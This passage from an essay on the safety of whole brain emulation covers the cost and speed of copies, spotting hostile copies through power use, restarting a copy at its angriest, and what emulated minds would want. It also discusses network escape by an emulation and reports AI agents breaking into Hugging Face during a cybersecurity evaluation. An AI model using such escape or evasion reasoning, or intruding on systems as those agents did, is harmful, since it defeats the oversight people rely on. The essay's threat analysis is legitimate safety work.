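| One copy at five times human speed | 5 | 5 | 5 | $350 million |
| 100 copies at human speed | 2 | 9 | 50 | $35 billion |
| 100 copies at five times human speed | 10 | 46 | 251 | $35 billion |

A hundred copies would barely speed up a task that one mind has to think through from beginning to end, but they could be formidable at searching a million computers for weaknesses or deceiving thousands of people at once. The formula also ignores the time copies would spend coordinating, which would reduce the gain, though they may need less coordination because they think alike.

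The cost is a better argument for safety, at least at first. Running a copy would cost $35 billion a year, far more than hiring a skilled professional at about $200 an hour and more than nearly any criminal could afford. But these are today's prices, and the technology may arrive in the late 2040s. If the price of computing halves every two years, a copy would cost no more than the professional after about 11 to 15 years, so cost would offer less protection by the time emulations arrive than it would today.

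Wong expects a hostile copy's electricity use to reveal it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. That would stand out in an ordinary office building but not in a large AI data centre, where Wong relies on constant monitoring instead.

His argument that anger fades has a similar gap. A builder can save a simulation's state and restart it from that point, as builders do when they rewind a simulated fly. Someone who wanted a furious copy could save it at its angriest and restart it from that moment every morning, so its anger would only have to last a day.

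The benefit of choosing a decent original also looks different when there are many copies. Suppose that one person in a thousand would attempt something terrible if they lived as an emulation. (The number is invented.) With a thousand emulations of different people, the chance that at least one would try is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If a thousand simulations are all copies of one person, the chance that any of them would try something dangerous stays close to 0.1% for as long as they think alike. But if that person is the one in a thousand who would try, all the copies would try together. A group of copies would therefore usually be peaceful, but its rare failures would be much harder to contain.

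### Part of a brain

Engineers may learn enough about the brain to use some of its methods in AI long before anyone can copy a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this is the real danger. Researchers must make partial emulations before they can make a complete one, and AI developers could use the partial ones to build more capable systems that don't behave like any particular person. The essay compares this with AI safety research, which it blames for speeding up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Bostrom had a similar worry about AI built from an incomplete understanding of the brain.

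The strength of the objection depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation research would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner. The figure is little more than a guess, but recent AI systems have advanced without a map of any mammal's brain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has given the most precise account of what might go wrong. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. It starts with almost no useful knowledge at birth and acquires knowledge and skills from experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It follows rules built in by evolution and sends the learning system signals that mark things as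 good or bad, for example by rewarding eating when the body is hungry.

When a child burns a finger on a stove, the steering system responds to the pain but has no concept of a stove. The learning system links the pain to the stove, and the child avoids stoves from then on. A person with the same learning system but a different steering system would end up wanting different things.

| What engineers copy | What the machine would probably want |
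|---|---|
| The learning system, with no rewards | Nothing in particular |
| The learning system, with rewards the engineers choose | Whatever it has learned to associate with those rewards |
| The learning system and all human innate drives | Roughly what people want, including company, status and sometimes revenge |

Byrnes expects engineers to end up in the second row. The learning system is what makes a brain intelligent, so they have a strong commercial reason to work out how it operates. They will also need some innate drives, such as curiosity, because a machine that never explores learns little. But they can build a capable machine without the drives behind compassion, guilt and the wish for other people's approval, which scientists also understand least. Byrnes compares the result to a highly competent sociopath, since it might know exactly what hurts people and feel no reluctance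 to do it.

Byrnes's argument relies on disputed neuroscience. If the human cortex has more built-in structure than he believes, engineers who copied it might get some human values along with the intelligence. Nobody has identified the circuits for compassion well enough to know how much of them lies outside the cortex. His argument still seems broadly right, since engineers usually get a product working before they try to make it kind.

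The inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins drew the opposite conclusion from a similar division. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that a machine modelled on the cortex would have no urge to fight or dominate, because such urges come from older parts of the brain. He compared the cortex's knowledge to a map, which can guide a traveller but has no goals. People often make the same point by saying that an AI has no limbic system, the group of brain structures traditionally associated with emotion.

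Hawkins is right about inherited aggression. The cells that make mice attack are in the hypothalamus, so an engineer who leaves out the hypothalamus also leaves out those cells. His argument is weaker against planned harm. A map is safe because it does nothing, but people will want machines that act, and they will have to give those machines goals. Omohundro's reasoning then applies even without a limbic system. A machine that had never felt anger could still push someone aside because they were in the way of its goal.

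Byrnes also disagrees with the case against emulation research about brain maps. He thinks mapping brains could improve safety, because a detailed map of the hypothalamus might show how social instincts work and let engineers build something like them. That would be a reason to map the steering system first, even though the learning system is more useful for making money.

### What would a body add?

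A brain simulation that needs 20,000 processors does not fit inside a robot, so unless computers shrink enormously, an emulated person would have to control the robot from a data centre over a network. The robot would be fairly easy to stop, because a timer like the Strandbeest's would cut the motors soon after somebody unplugged the link. The emulated person would go on thinking in the data centre and might not care much about losing the robot.

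Without a body, the same person could still send emails, move money and hire people to do physical work. In July 2026, AI agents with no bodies broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI, according to an August report by the research organization METR. An emulation's size would make it harder for it to escape over a network than for most programs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts its memory at 3 to 5 petabytes. Sending 4 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take almost four days, and the data centre receiving it would need thousands of free processors.

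The robot would let the emulation act physically wherever the robot was, without persuading anybody to help. It could reconnect a cable, lock a door or guard the computers that ran its own brain. It would be no stronger than the same robot with a fly's brain. However, an emulated person could wait to push somebody until they reached the top of a staircase, whereas a robot with a copied attack circuit would push them wherever they happened to be standing. A push from a walking humanoid might only bruise somebody on level ground. At the top of a 3 m staircase, the same push could send a 70 kg person into a fall that releases about 2,000 joules, over 80 times the kinetic energy of the walking robot.

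Leaving out the robot body would not necessarily make the simulation safer. A human brain normally receives constant signals from skin, muscles and organs, and people can become anxious or hallucinate when deprived of most sensations for long enough. An emulation with no body, or a crude one, might suffer in the same way. Its makers could give it a virtual body in a virtual room, which would supply the sensations without letting it physically harm anyone.
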